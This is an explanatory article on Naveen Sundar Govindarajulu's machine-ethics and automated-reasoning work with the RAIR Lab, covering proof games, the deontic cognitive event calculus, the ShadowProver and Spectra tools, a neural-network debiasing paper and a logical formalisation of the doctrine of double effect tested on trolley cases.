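# Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu's research with the RAIR Lab on machine ethics

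## Who is Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, and what was their part in the RAIR Lab?

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu is a computer scientist who has published mainly on automated reasoning and on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines choose or judge actions by ethical standards. They earned a doctorate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York, in 2013. Over the next decade they and their doctoral adviser, Selmer Bringsjord, wrote a series of papers that express ethical principles in formal logic, so that a computer can reason with them.

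Machine ethics is narrower than the ethics of technology, which also covers how people ought to build and use machines. It typically concerns a machine that has to make a decision with nobody there to ask. In *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute described a robot medic that comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone while carrying urgently needed medication to a field hospital. Stopping would delay the medication, and if the robot does stop, it may find that only traction, which causes intense pain, will prevent fatal bleeding.

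One way to build such a machine is logicist AI, in which an artificial agent decides what to do by automated reasoning over statements in a formal logic. The robot medic would store statements about the wound, its orders and its duties, and act on what follows from them. Most current AI systems instead learn numerical weights from data, and people can rarely tell from the weights why a system made a particular choice. Much of logicist AI's appeal for ethics is that a person can check its derivations line by line.

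The Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab has existed for more than two decades and describes its tools and systems as "invariably based on reasoning". Its director, Selmer Bringsjord, is a professor of computer science and cognitive science with a doctorate in philosophy. His Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute faculty profile lists logic-based AI and machine ethics among his main interests.

### Proof and its limits

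A formal logic has an exact grammar for statements and a fixed set of rules for inferring one statement from others. A proof is a list of statements in which every line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Suppose the premises are "every medic carries a kit", written ∀x (Medic(x) → Kit(x)), and "R is a medic", written Medic(R). One rule lets the reasoner replace x with R, which gives Medic(R) → Kit(R). Another rule combines that line with Medic(R) to give Kit(R), which means "R carries a kit". A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a given statement from given premises.

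The example needs first-order logic, which can represent objects, their properties, and "every" and "some". Propositional logic, which is simpler, treats whole statements as units and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each sentence about the medic would be a separate letter, with nothing to connect it to the others.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that first-order logic is undecidable, which means that no program can take any premises and any conclusion and always stop with the right answer about whether the conclusion follows. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. Propositional logic is decidable because a program can try every combination of true and false.

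### The thesis: proving theorems by playing games

Govindarajulu's doctoral thesis, *Uncomputable games*, starts from the undecidability of first-order logic. Govindarajulu (2013) argued that it is worth asking crowds of people to help because no better algorithm or faster hardware will ever cover all first-order problems. Most people know no logic, so the thesis presents two games, the Catabot Rescue Game and the Catabot Building Game, in which a player constructs a first-order proof without seeing any logic.

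Undecidability alone is a weak argument for crowdsourcing proofs, because a program with enough time will find any first-order proof that a player could find. People might, however, find proofs faster. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2016) make this stronger argument in *Crowdsourcing Theorem Proving via Natural Games*. They observe that hard proofs usually need insight, for example a stock of lemmas (intermediate results) that makes a very long proof short. Experts supply this insight today, but few people know both theorem proving and, say, hardware design. A puzzle that hides the subject matter might let anyone good at spotting structure supply it instead.

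They set five conditions for such a game. People must want to play it for its own sake, it must not require logic, and it should depend on physical intuition rather than language. A finished game must translate into a readable proof, and the game must not grow out of proportion to the problem. The fourth condition rules out puzzles about tiling an infinite plane, which are also undecidable and easy to explain but have no finite certificate when the answer is yes.

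The rescue game is based on a proof method called resolution. Resolution works on clauses, which are statements of the form "A or B or not C". When one clause contains a letter and another contains its negation, the prover may remove that pair and join what remains. For example, "P2 or P3" and "not P3" give "P2". To prove a conclusion, the prover adds its negation to the premises and keeps resolving until an empty clause appears. The empty clause is a contradiction, so the premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true, and the conclusion follows.

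In the game, each clause is a "catabot", a robotic caterpillar with a head and a body of blocks. A block with three positive limbs stands for P3, and a block with three negative limbs stands for "not P3". The player mates two catabots that carry an opposite pair of blocks like these. Their child inherits all the other blocks, and identical blocks merge. A blob has locked the catabots in a room with a door so small that only a head with no body, which stands for the empty clause, can get out. The design for the full first-order game adds tanks of water, which stand for variables, and bricks that drop into them.

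Govindarajulu built only the propositional part. The version they released had 50 levels, of which six were tutorials and a program generated the other 44 at random from four letters and their negations. Level 7 has eight clauses, and the shortest human solution takes four steps:

1. "P3 or not P4" and "P4 or P3" give P3.
2. P3 and "not P3 or not P2" give "not P2".
3. "P2 or not P4" and "P2 or P4" give P2.
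4. P2 and "not P2" give the empty clause.

Prover9, a widely used theorem prover, found no solution in fewer than six steps, and the proof from another prover, SNARK, had at least five steps.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reported two trials. In the first, about 60 people downloaded the iPad version within ten days of its release, and about 15 players completed 400 games. Four players solved every level, and at least two of those four had no training in formal logic. One of those two found shorter proofs than Prover9 on all but one of the 44 levels. The second trial was a week-long contest in an introductory logic class, whose students knew propositional logic but not resolution. Around 80 users completed 1,766 games, and 22 of them finished all the levels.

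These results are striking for such a small trial, but they concern the length of proofs, not the ability to find them. Four letters allow only sixteen combinations of true and false, so a computer can settle any of these levels at once. The scoring also gave players more points for shorter solutions, whereas a prover like Prover9 normally searches for any proof, not the shortest one. Still, finding the shortest proof is hard even in propositional logic, and people with no training did well at it. The two researchers called the results "nowhere close to a full validation of our goal". Nobody had yet proved a new first-order theorem by playing, and the full first-order games had not been built for the thesis.

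### After 2013

Govindarajulu stayed at RPI as a postdoctoral researcher with Bringsjord, and by May 2014 the two were part of a robot ethics project for the US Navy. The Office of Naval Research funded the project under a Defense Department programme for multi-university research. Naval Technology reported a grant of $7.5 million for the whole group, which Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University led. Bertram Malle headed the work at Brown University, and consultants came from Georgetown and Yale.

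RPI was responsible for the higher-level reasoning. In Bringsjord's plan, a robot first puts every decision through a very fast ethical check in a simple logic. If the check finds something serious, the robot switches to slower deliberation in a richer logic. Bringsjord told Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that the second stage is needed because no finite set of rules written in advance can cover every situation in war. The Tufts HRI Lab, which ran the project, also expected the system to produce proofs and arguments justifying a robot's choices to people.

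In an early project, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and their colleague Mei Si prepared two robots for a conference in Chicago in May 2014. One gives in to the temptation to take revenge, while the other, controlled by the team's moral logic, resists it. The accompanying paper, "Akratic Robots and the Computational Logic Thereof", takes its title from akrasia, the philosophical term for acting against one's better judgement. Bringsjord is its first author and Govindarajulu its second.

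That order is typical of the early ethics papers. In the publication list that the RAIR Lab compiled for the Navy project, Bringsjord also comes first on a chapter with Govindarajulu about building ethical controls into a robot's operating system, and on a 2015 paper about robots that pass a test of self-consciousness, where Govindarajulu is third of five. From 2017 the order turns round in the more technical work:

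- Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalised a principle about when an act that also does harm is permissible.
- Govindarajulu, Bringsjord, Rikhiya Ghosh and Vasanth Sarathy took up virtue ethics in "Towards the Engineering of Virtuous Machines" (2019).
- Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, dealt with automating proofs in the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), the lab's main logic for ethics.

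The first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, but author order doesn't show who had which idea. Apart from the thesis, the work most clearly credited to Govindarajulu individually is ShadowProver, the theorem prover used in the double-effect paper. They distribute the software from their own code repository. Bringsjord co-authored all of these ethics papers, and in 2023 the two also argued together for logic-based AI safety.

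Govindarajulu held jobs in industry during much of this research. The 2016 games paper lists their affiliation as Yahoo, in Sunnyvale, California. The 2017 and 2019 papers list RPI or the lab, but a printed affiliation does not prove that Govindarajulu held a post there. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020), by Savani, White and Govindarajulu, also lists the lab under Govindarajulu's name, although according to its acknowledgements Govindarajulu was working at the company Abacus.AI at the time. As of August 2026, the RAIR Lab's *Current Members* listed Govindarajulu among the alumni, as a machine learning engineer at Meta.

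### Bias in trained neural networks

The 2020 paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is about correcting bias in neural networks and does not use logic. Developers often take a large neural network that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task. If the network turns out to treat groups of people differently, most remedies are of little use, because some require retraining it from scratch and others only adjust its final predictions. Savani and colleagues proposed using a modest amount of new data to change the trained network's weights.

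They first fixed what counts as success. A network's score is its accuracy if its bias is below a limit, which they set at 0.05, and zero otherwise. One measure of bias is the difference between two groups in how often the network gives a positive answer. They then tried three ways of raising the score:

- Random perturbation multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, many times over, and keeps the version that scores best.
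- Layer-wise optimisation applies a search algorithm to one layer of the network at a time, since searching all the weights together would cost too much.
- Adversarial fine-tuning trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the first one's bias. Training by gradient descent needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. Most bias measures do not, but the critic's estimate does, so the first network can learn to reduce it.

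The tests used three tables of personal records and one set of images. COMPAS records whether more than 10,000 criminal defendants reoffended, the Adult Census data lists the incomes of more than 40,000 people, and the Bank Marketing data covers more than 48,000 people who received sales calls. CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Before any repair, the team trained the same network ten times with different random starting points and found that bias varied about ten times as much as accuracy did. Two equally accurate networks can therefore differ a good deal in fairness by chance alone.

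On the tabular data, all three methods tended to do well, although keeping bias under the limit was harder on new data. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiles, adversarial fine-tuning reached a balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) of 0.905 to 0.917, compared with 0.529 to 0.591 for random perturbation and 0.523 to 0.535 for the unmodified network. Guessing would give 0.5, so the gain is large partly because the unmodified network did so poorly. An older method that adjusts only the predictions had raw scores of about 0.98, but a raw score counts only if bias is under the limit. The paper acknowledges that the comparison also favoured the new methods in one respect, because they could optimise the score used to judge them, while each older method targeted a single measure of fairness.

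In NeurIPS's reviews of *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020), the four referees expressed reservations. One questioned the novelty and objected that the methods handle only one protected attribute at a time, so COMPAS needed separate runs for race and sex. Another saw little gain from the two elaborate methods over random perturbation, even after the authors replied. A third lowered their score because an earlier technique, Multiaccuracy Boost, already tackled essentially the same problem. The meta-reviewer still called the work "a simple idea that works", and asked for a fuller account of earlier research. The CelebA scores partly address the second referee's objection for images, but it stands for tabular data, where random perturbation did about as well as the more complicated methods.

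## How do the lab's ethical logic and its theorem prover work?

Ethical judgements often depend on what someone knew, believed or intended. Serving nuts to a guest with an allergy is much worse if the host knew about the allergy. A logic for machine ethics therefore has to represent states of mind as well as events, and ordinary first-order logic is badly suited to that.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord demonstrate the difficulty with a murder case. An agent, a, knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife, but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe does own the knife. A detective who has not yet traced the knife could easily be in this position. But suppose that "knows" is an ordinary predicate, K:

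1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) is a premise: a knows that the knife's owner is the killer.
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)) is a premise: a does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe = owner(knife) is a premise.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)) follows from lines 1 and 3, by putting "Moe" in place of "owner(knife)".
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other.

The mistake is in line 4. First-order logic lets a reasoner swap two names for the same thing anywhere in a statement. The swap is harmless in "the knife's owner is tall", but it can fail in a statement about what one person knows about another, because that knowledge depends on how the first person thinks of the second. The contradiction also affects conclusions that have nothing to do with Moe, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including that every action is permitted.

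Logicians call a context "intensional" (with an s) if such swaps are unsafe in it. The RAIR Lab handles these contexts with modal operators, which are symbols with their own rules, and a reasoner may not swap names inside them. *The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus DCEC* says that the same substitution causes errors if beliefs are stored as fluents, which are conditions that can hold at one time and not at another. It adds that more complex encodings in first-order logic "all seem to fail".

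### Events, minds and duties

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) gives every object a type, much as a programming language does. The types include agents, moments, events, fluents and kinds of action. "Eating" is a kind of action, and action(jack, eating) is an event.

The first-order core is the event calculus, an established method of representing change. Its main statements concern which events happen, which fluents they start or end, and which fluents hold at a given moment. If the robot medic tightens a tourniquet at moment 2, for example, that starts the fluent "the bleeding is under control". The fluent still holds at moment 5 unless an event in between ends it, such as someone loosening the tourniquet. Nobody has to list everything that stays the same, but a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary first-order proof.

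The modal operators come on top of this core:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | a perceives at time t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | φ is common knowledge at t |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | if φ holds, a ought at t to see to it that χ |

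The statement φ can contain further operators, so the language can express that Jack believes that Jill believes something. Under the rules of inference, perceiving something implies knowing it, knowing it implies believing it, and whatever an agent knows is true. If a tells b that φ, then b believes that a believes φ, but b need not believe φ. Agents also know everything that follows from what they know. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that this is not true of people, and suggest that the rule fits organisations and other deliberate actors better.

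The obligation operator takes a condition as well as an action. Standard deontic logic, the older logic of duty, has a one-place "ought", which causes a problem that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm illustrated in 1963 with a puzzle. The puzzle has four statements: you ought to help your neighbour; it ought to be that, if you help, you tell them you are coming; if you do not help, you ought not to tell them; and you do not help. The first two imply that you ought to tell them and the last two imply that you ought not to, which standard deontic logic treats as a contradiction. With a two-place operator, telling them is a duty given that you help, and not telling them is a duty given that you don't, so the duties no longer conflict. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, their operator blocks the whole standard list of such contradictions.

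### How a duty becomes an intention

A robot that can only state its duties will not act on them, so the calculus needs a rule that links duty to intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, give it three premises:

- B(a, t, φ): the agent believes that the condition holds.
- B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)): the agent believes that it has the duty.
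- O(a, t, φ, χ): the agent really does have the duty.

The conclusion is K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)), which means the agent knows that it intends χ. If the medic believes that a Marine is bleeding, and correctly believes that it ought to treat anyone who is bleeding, it forms the intention to treat the Marine. In a simpler version from 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues left out the third premise and replaced the intention with a goal. A robot with that rule would also pursue duties it mistakenly believes it has.

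Under a neighbouring rule, an agent who intends something perceives that it happens. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remark that this ignores agents who fail to carry out their intentions. The effect is larger than they suggest, because the rules together imply that an agent who recognises a duty intends to do it, perceives and knows that it is done, and therefore does it. It is then contradictory to say that an agent recognises its duty and neglects it. Chisholm's puzzle also returns for an agent who believes that it ought to help, because the rules prove that it does help. Any model of akrasia, such as the lab's vengeful robot, needs a version of the calculus without at least one of these rules.

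### Meaning without possible worlds

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define each operator in their logic, such as "knows", by the rules for proving statements that contain it. Most logicians instead use possible worlds, taking "a knows that φ" to mean that φ is true in every world that a cannot rule out. In their 2019 workshop slides, *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject this account because they consider possible worlds an unrealistic picture of how minds work, and because knowledge needs a justification, which is hard to model with worlds. They don't object to using worlds for necessity and possibility.

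The argument about justification is stronger, because a proof is a kind of justification that a robot could show to someone. The objection that possible worlds are unrealistic also applies to the DCEC. Critics mainly complain that the possible-worlds account makes agents know every consequence of what they know, and the lab's own rules do the same.

Defining meaning by proof makes the language easy to extend, because a new operator only needs inference rules. But it also removes the usual way to check those rules, which is to see whether they ever lead from statements that are true in a model to one that is false in it.

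Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced the family of cognitive calculi in 2008 to model the false-belief task, a psychological test in which a child has to predict that someone will look for an object where that person wrongly thinks it is. In *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also credit Arkoudas and Bringsjord with the first working implementation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord co-wrote a formal specification of the DCEC in 2013, and Govindarajulu's most distinctive addition is the program that finds proofs in it.

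### ShadowProver

Good first-order theorem provers already existed, and earlier builders of modal provers had reused them in two ways. Some turned the modal operators into ordinary predicates, which is fast but leads to the knife contradiction. Others wrote out the whole system of modal rules as first-order statements and had the prover reason about those, which is accurate but which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call "excruciatingly slow".

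ShadowProver keeps modal reasoning outside the first-order prover. The RAIR Lab's paper *ShadowProver* describes a three-step loop. The program first replaces every modal statement with a plain letter, its "shadow". It then passes the result to SNARK, an existing first-order prover. If SNARK finds no proof, ShadowProver applies whatever modal rules it can to the original premises, adds the conclusions, and starts again. Users can add their own modal rules.

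The knife case makes a good example. The premises are K(a, t, Killer(owner(knife))) and Moe = owner(knife), and the statement to prove is Killer(Moe).

1. ShadowProver replaces the first premise with the letter s. SNARK receives s and Moe = owner(knife), and cannot get to Killer(Moe).
2. Whatever an agent knows is true, so ShadowProver adds Killer(owner(knife)) to the premises.
3. SNARK now receives s, Moe = owner(knife) and Killer(owner(knife)). It swaps the names and proves Killer(Moe).

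So Moe is the killer, but the agent still does not know it. The goal K(a, t, Killer(Moe)) would get a different letter, and nothing connects the two letters. SNARK cannot swap names inside a letter, so it cannot make the faulty step from the knife proof. Once the agent learns that Moe owns the knife, ShadowProver applies the same kind of reasoning to what the agent knows, which now includes both facts, and concludes that the agent knows who the killer is.

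### What an ethical logic needs

In their 2019 paper, Govindarajulu and colleagues listed what a logic must have if it is to express ethical principles:

- It needs several modal operators, because principles mention beliefs, intentions and duties together.
- It needs times attached to them, because what counts is what the agent intended when it acted.
- It needs beliefs about oneself as oneself. A robot may believe that unit 7 will be destroyed without realising that it is unit 7, and this matters for any principle about self-sacrifice.
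- It needs "every" and "some", to compare actions and rank them by their consequences.

The theorem prover must also handle simple arithmetic and causation directly, explain its reasoning in a form people can check, and find the most ethical action as well as confirm that a given action is ethical.

The paper contains a small fragment of the DCEC that has operators only for belief, obligation and goals. This fragment meets every requirement for the logic except the one for beliefs about oneself. SNARK includes a theory of simple arithmetic, but the team said only that their algorithm can satisfy some of the requirements. They left uncertainty and counterfactuals ("if things had been different") off the core list because researchers had discussed them less, although they accepted that some ethical theories may need both.

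### Gaps in the proof method

Govindarajulu and colleagues left it to future work to prove that the algorithm is sound and complete. It is sound if it accepts only proofs that the rules of the calculus allow, and complete if it finds a proof whenever the rules allow one. Both properties are important because the system's main appeal is that people can trust its derivations.

The published sketch assumes that the first-order prover reports failure whenever no proof exists, but first-order logic is undecidable, so no prover can do this in every case. The loop could therefore hang on its first call to SNARK, even if a single modal rule would have supplied the missing line. A time limit that grows with each round would fix this.

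The prover may be unsound when a variable occurs inside a modal statement. An example has three premises: if anyone is bleeding, the robot believes that they are wounded; if the robot believes that anyone is wounded, it treats them; and Ann is bleeding. The belief is written B(robot, t, Wounded(x)). The procedure in the sketch replaces this formula with the letter s, which has no link to x. Ann's bleeding then proves s, and s proves that the robot treats everybody, including people who are well. The actual code may handle variables more carefully than the sketch does, but a proof of soundness would have had to cover this case.

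Later work does not seem to have supplied the missing proofs. The closest is in the 2019 workshop slides, where Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define truth for a tiny language that has belief but no times, duties or quantifiers, and prove that the resolution rule preserves truth in that language.

There is also no benchmark comparing the lab's prover with others. Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote that direct comparison was impossible because no similar reasoning system existed for the DCEC, and they planned to isolate fragments that other provers could handle. However, the lab's website lists TALOS, which uses the first-order prover SPASS to reason in a variant of the calculus, so at least one comparison may have been possible. The QMLTP library also provides a shared set of test problems for quantified modal logic. In *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems*, Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller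 (2022) used it to compare dedicated modal provers with a method that translates modal problems into classical logic. They found the translation reliable, and successful when used with the best current provers. It encodes the meaning of the operators in terms of possible worlds, not the rules of proof, so it is neither of the two older methods that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord criticise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord could not simply adopt it for the DCEC, because they reject possible worlds, but it weakens the case that shadowing is the only way to be both fast and accurate.

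Undecidability cannot be eliminated, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest storing common proof patterns for reuse. They also note that software verification is workable despite the same obstacle.

### Spectra, a planner that uses the prover

A theorem prover can check whether a statement follows, but a robot also has to work out what to do. Spectra searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. It extends STRIPS, a classic design in which a state is a list of simple facts and each action adds some facts and deletes others. Spectra allows any DCEC formula in place of these simple facts. The original *Spectra* page is under Govindarajulu's GitHub account. In *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues used Spectra in a "smart" meeting room that tracks what the people in it believe. One of their sample goals is for Jack to believe that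 Jill believes there is one block on the table.

Brandon Rozek later worked on the planner with Bringsjord. *Spectra* (Rozek and Bringsjord 2024) describes a version that works with any logic that has a suitable automated reasoner. In one example, agents a, b and c are in the left of two rooms. Agent a wants b, but not c, to learn a secret, and also wants to believe that b has learned it. Spectra found two plans. In one, a and b move to the right-hand room and a shares the secret there. In the other, c leaves and a shares it in the left-hand room. Another example has a safe with two possible combinations. After the agent has tried both, the planner can prove that the safe is open without determining which one worked.

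Neither example is about ethics. The one with the secret uses a fragment of the DCEC that has no times and no obligation operator, and the one with the safe uses ordinary first-order logic. Both are very small, and larger problems are likely to be hard. Spectra has no estimate of how far a state is from the goal, so it searches blindly in order of cost, and it calls the theorem prover repeatedly. Rozek and Bringsjord put a time limit on each call and count a timeout as failure. The documentation for RAIR Lab's *Spectra* lists large domains as a drawback of conventional planners, which often write out every possible action in advance. Spectra avoids this step, but that does not make its own search efficient.

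The original project page proposed two remedies. One is templates for common plans, which the planner then verifies. The other is special-purpose code that bypasses formal reasoning for certain steps, which loses some of the checkability the lab values. In *Automated Cognitive Planning and Plan Recognition*, the lab stresses that Spectra produces a proof that the agent can perform each action in a plan. As of August 2026, the lab was also developing a system on top of Spectra to infer other agents' goals from their actions.

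Both programs are publicly available, but they are research code and take some effort to run. The lab archived an older copy of *ShadowProver* in October 2023 and keeps it only because another of its programs depends on it. As of November 2025, the instructions for the lab's current copy called for Java 8 and warned of failures on newer versions. As of March 2026, the planner, Spectra, needed Java 17, so anyone who installs it has to run the prover on a version that the prover's instructions advise against. James Oswald has written a separate program, *Eminence Prover*, for the same family of logics. It also uses shadowing but can call on several other theorem provers.

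## Which ethical principles were turned into logic, and what did the tests show?

The lab has formalised the doctrine of double effect (DDE) in more detail than any other principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle sometimes permits a person to cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve pain, knowing that it could shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain.

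Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose the doctrine of double effect partly because many legal systems use it and partly because Marc Hauser and colleagues had found that people's choices in a series of moral dilemmas fit it, whatever their background. But they also cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged a robot differently from a human in the same dilemma. That makes it less clear that a robot should follow the standard people apply to one another.

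### The conditions

An act complies with the doctrine if it meets five conditions, and the 2017 paper formalises the first four. In the formulas, Γ is the set of premises, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". Agent a performs act α at time t in situation σ. The function μ(f, y) gives the value of fluent f at moment y, and H is the last moment considered.

| | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
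| F1 | The act is not forbidden | Γ ⊢ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
| F2 | The net good exceeds a threshold γ | For each moment y from t+1 to H, take the total μ(f, y) of the fluents that α starts, minus the total for those it ends. The sum over all moments is greater than γ |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect | Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some good effect g |
| F3b | The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for every bad effect b |
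| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) |
| F5 | If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have to act | Left for later work |

Ending something bad also counts as a good effect, and ending something good counts as a bad one, so F3a, F3b and F4 have further variants for those cases.

The formula for F1 in the table corrects the preprint's Γ ⊬ ¬O(…), under which an act passes if the premises do not prove that it is allowed. That is the reverse of the condition as stated in words. Elsewhere in the published version, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require a system to report ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ), which means that φ is not forbidden, so they probably meant that the premises must prove this. Another possible correction is Γ ⊬ O(…), under which an act passes unless the premises prove that it is forbidden. The choice matters because this second version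 allows anything the programmer forgot to prohibit.

The symbol ▷ in F4 means "is a means to", and the DCEC had no way to express this. The paper's test is to remove everything involved in the bad effect and see whether the good effect still follows:

1. List everything that the bad effect b names. For "P3 is dead", the list contains only P3.
2. Delete every premise that mentions anything on the list.
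3. If the remaining premises prove that the good effect does not happen, b was a means to it. Otherwise b was a side effect.

For instance, if someone breaks a window by throwing a stone, removing the stone leaves the window whole, so the throw was a means. The printed formula again differs from the explanation in words. It subtracts the premises that do not mention the listed things, leaving only those that do, and the published version does the same. The reported results match the explanation, so the error is probably in the notation and not in the program.

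### Two trolley cases

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two of the 19 trolley problems that Hauser and colleagues had used. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the second, the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which stops it but kills P3.

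Each death has a value of −1 at every moment from when it occurs, everything else has a value of 0, and the threshold is 0.5. The program simulates each case with and without the act, so the sensible reading of F2 is to count a prevented death as a gain. Two prevented deaths and one new one then give 2 − 1 = +1 at each moment once the trolley would have reached everyone, and both acts pass if the horizon is long enough. Read literally, F2 would reject both acts, because it counts only fluents that the act starts or ends, and the act neither starts nor ends a death it prevents.

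Both acts also pass F1, F3a and F3b, so the result depends on F4. To test the switch, the program deletes every premise about P3. The trolley still turns onto the side track and P1 and P2 still survive, so P3's death is a side effect. In the push case, deleting the premises about P3 also removes the push, so the trolley runs on and kills P1 and P2. P3's death therefore counts as a means, and the program rejects the act.

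| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F4 | Holds (0.49 s) | Fails (0.055 s) |

ShadowProver needed another 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both cases, so the whole test took about four seconds.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied much of the ethics by hand, setting the utilities and adding a premise that the agent ought to save P1 and P2. The rule that turns duties into intentions then makes the agent intend to save them, which satisfies F3a. The researchers would have preferred the agent to derive this duty from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects to save the people on the track. The program therefore shows that the conditions separate the two cases once someone has described the cases in the right terms, but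 not that a robot could produce such a description.

The doctrine requires the good to outweigh the harm by a significant amount, but with these values a net gain of one life always meets the threshold. Diverting a trolley from 1,001 people towards 1,000 others would pass. F2 also adds up the gain at every moment, so a longer horizon increases the total for any lasting gain. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say a longer horizon makes the doctrine stricter, which is true of F3b and F4 but not of F2 in cases like these.

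### Problems with the means test

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves give an awkward case for the test. Suppose someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks. The test removes both the bat and the window, because both are part of the first event, the hit. Without a window, nothing can break, so the test gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

This matters for ethics because the person who suffers the harm is often the person who benefits. The robot medic's patient, a Marine, needs traction, which is very painful but prevents fatal bleeding. Whether the test classes the pain as a means depends on how the programmer words the benefit. If the good effect is "the Marine is stable", removing the Marine removes the good effect, so the test classes the pain as a means. If the good effect is that "the Marine is bleeding" stops being true, the test does not class the pain as a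 means, because nothing can prove that an absent Marine is still bleeding.

The test can also go wrong when the two people are different. Suppose a nurse helps carry two patients out of a burning tent and inhales smoke. The patients would die without the nurse, so the test treats the nurse's injury as a means to saving them, even though only the nurse's help was needed.

Removing the whole person does help with an old criticism of the doctrine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as "the problem of closeness". Someone who pushes P3 could claim to intend only that a heavy body should stop the trolley, since the plan would work just as well if P3 survived. It is hard to say why the death is close enough to that aim to count as intended. F4 avoids this question because it removes P3, not just P3's death. F3b is still open to the problem because the premises give the agent no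 intention to harm P3, so the push passes F3b and only F4 rules it out.

The same point undermines the paper's claim to cover the doctrine of triple effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed for cases where harm is a means but most people still find the act acceptable. In one such case, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley would still kill P1 and P2 if P3's body did not stop it. Triple effect can allow the switch as long as the agent does not intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their version includes triple effect through the fourth condition, F4, but F4 forbids harm as a means and so rejects the switch. Dropping F4 would allow the switch, but it would also allow the push. The paper simulates neither the loop case nor any other case that needs triple effect.

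The formulas also treat every effect as certain. They cannot represent the difference between a push that has a one in ten chance of stopping the trolley and one that is sure to work, though the two are ethically very different. The researchers acknowledged this and planned a version with probabilities.

### The fifth condition

Condition F5 requires counterfactuals. Later in 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord split it into two parts. The agent must want to be in a different situation, where a permitted act with no bad effects is available, and must believe that it would not perform the harmful act in such a situation.

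Their rule is that "if φ were true, ψ would be true" follows from Γ if some of the premises in Γ are consistent with φ and, together with φ, prove ψ. The program searches for premises to drop until it finds a suitable set. For the trolley cases, it proved the first part of F5 in about 0.78 seconds and the second in about 8.4 seconds. Much of the result was already built into the premises, which included the rule that agents outside a dilemma choose an act with only good effects.

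The two also tried the method on 16 small problems with 2 to 15 premises each. Proving a correct counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average and 11.1 seconds at most. In one problem, the premises are that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. The program proves that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human.

But the rule is too permissive, because it allows opposite conclusions from the same supposition. If we suppose that Socrates is not mortal, we can drop "Socrates is human" and conclude that he would not be human, or drop "all humans are mortal" and conclude that he would still be human. The tests checked that no single counterfactual had a contradictory conclusion, but they did not check whether two counterfactuals could contradict each other. The proof that an agent would refuse the harmful act in a better situation is therefore weak evidence of reluctance, since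 the same premises might also prove that it would go ahead.

### Other formal versions of double effect

Two groups had already implemented the doctrine in logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. Fiona Berreby and colleagues did so in 2015 without counterfactuals. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used counterfactuals in 2016, but to decide whether a harm is a means, not to express the agent's reluctance.

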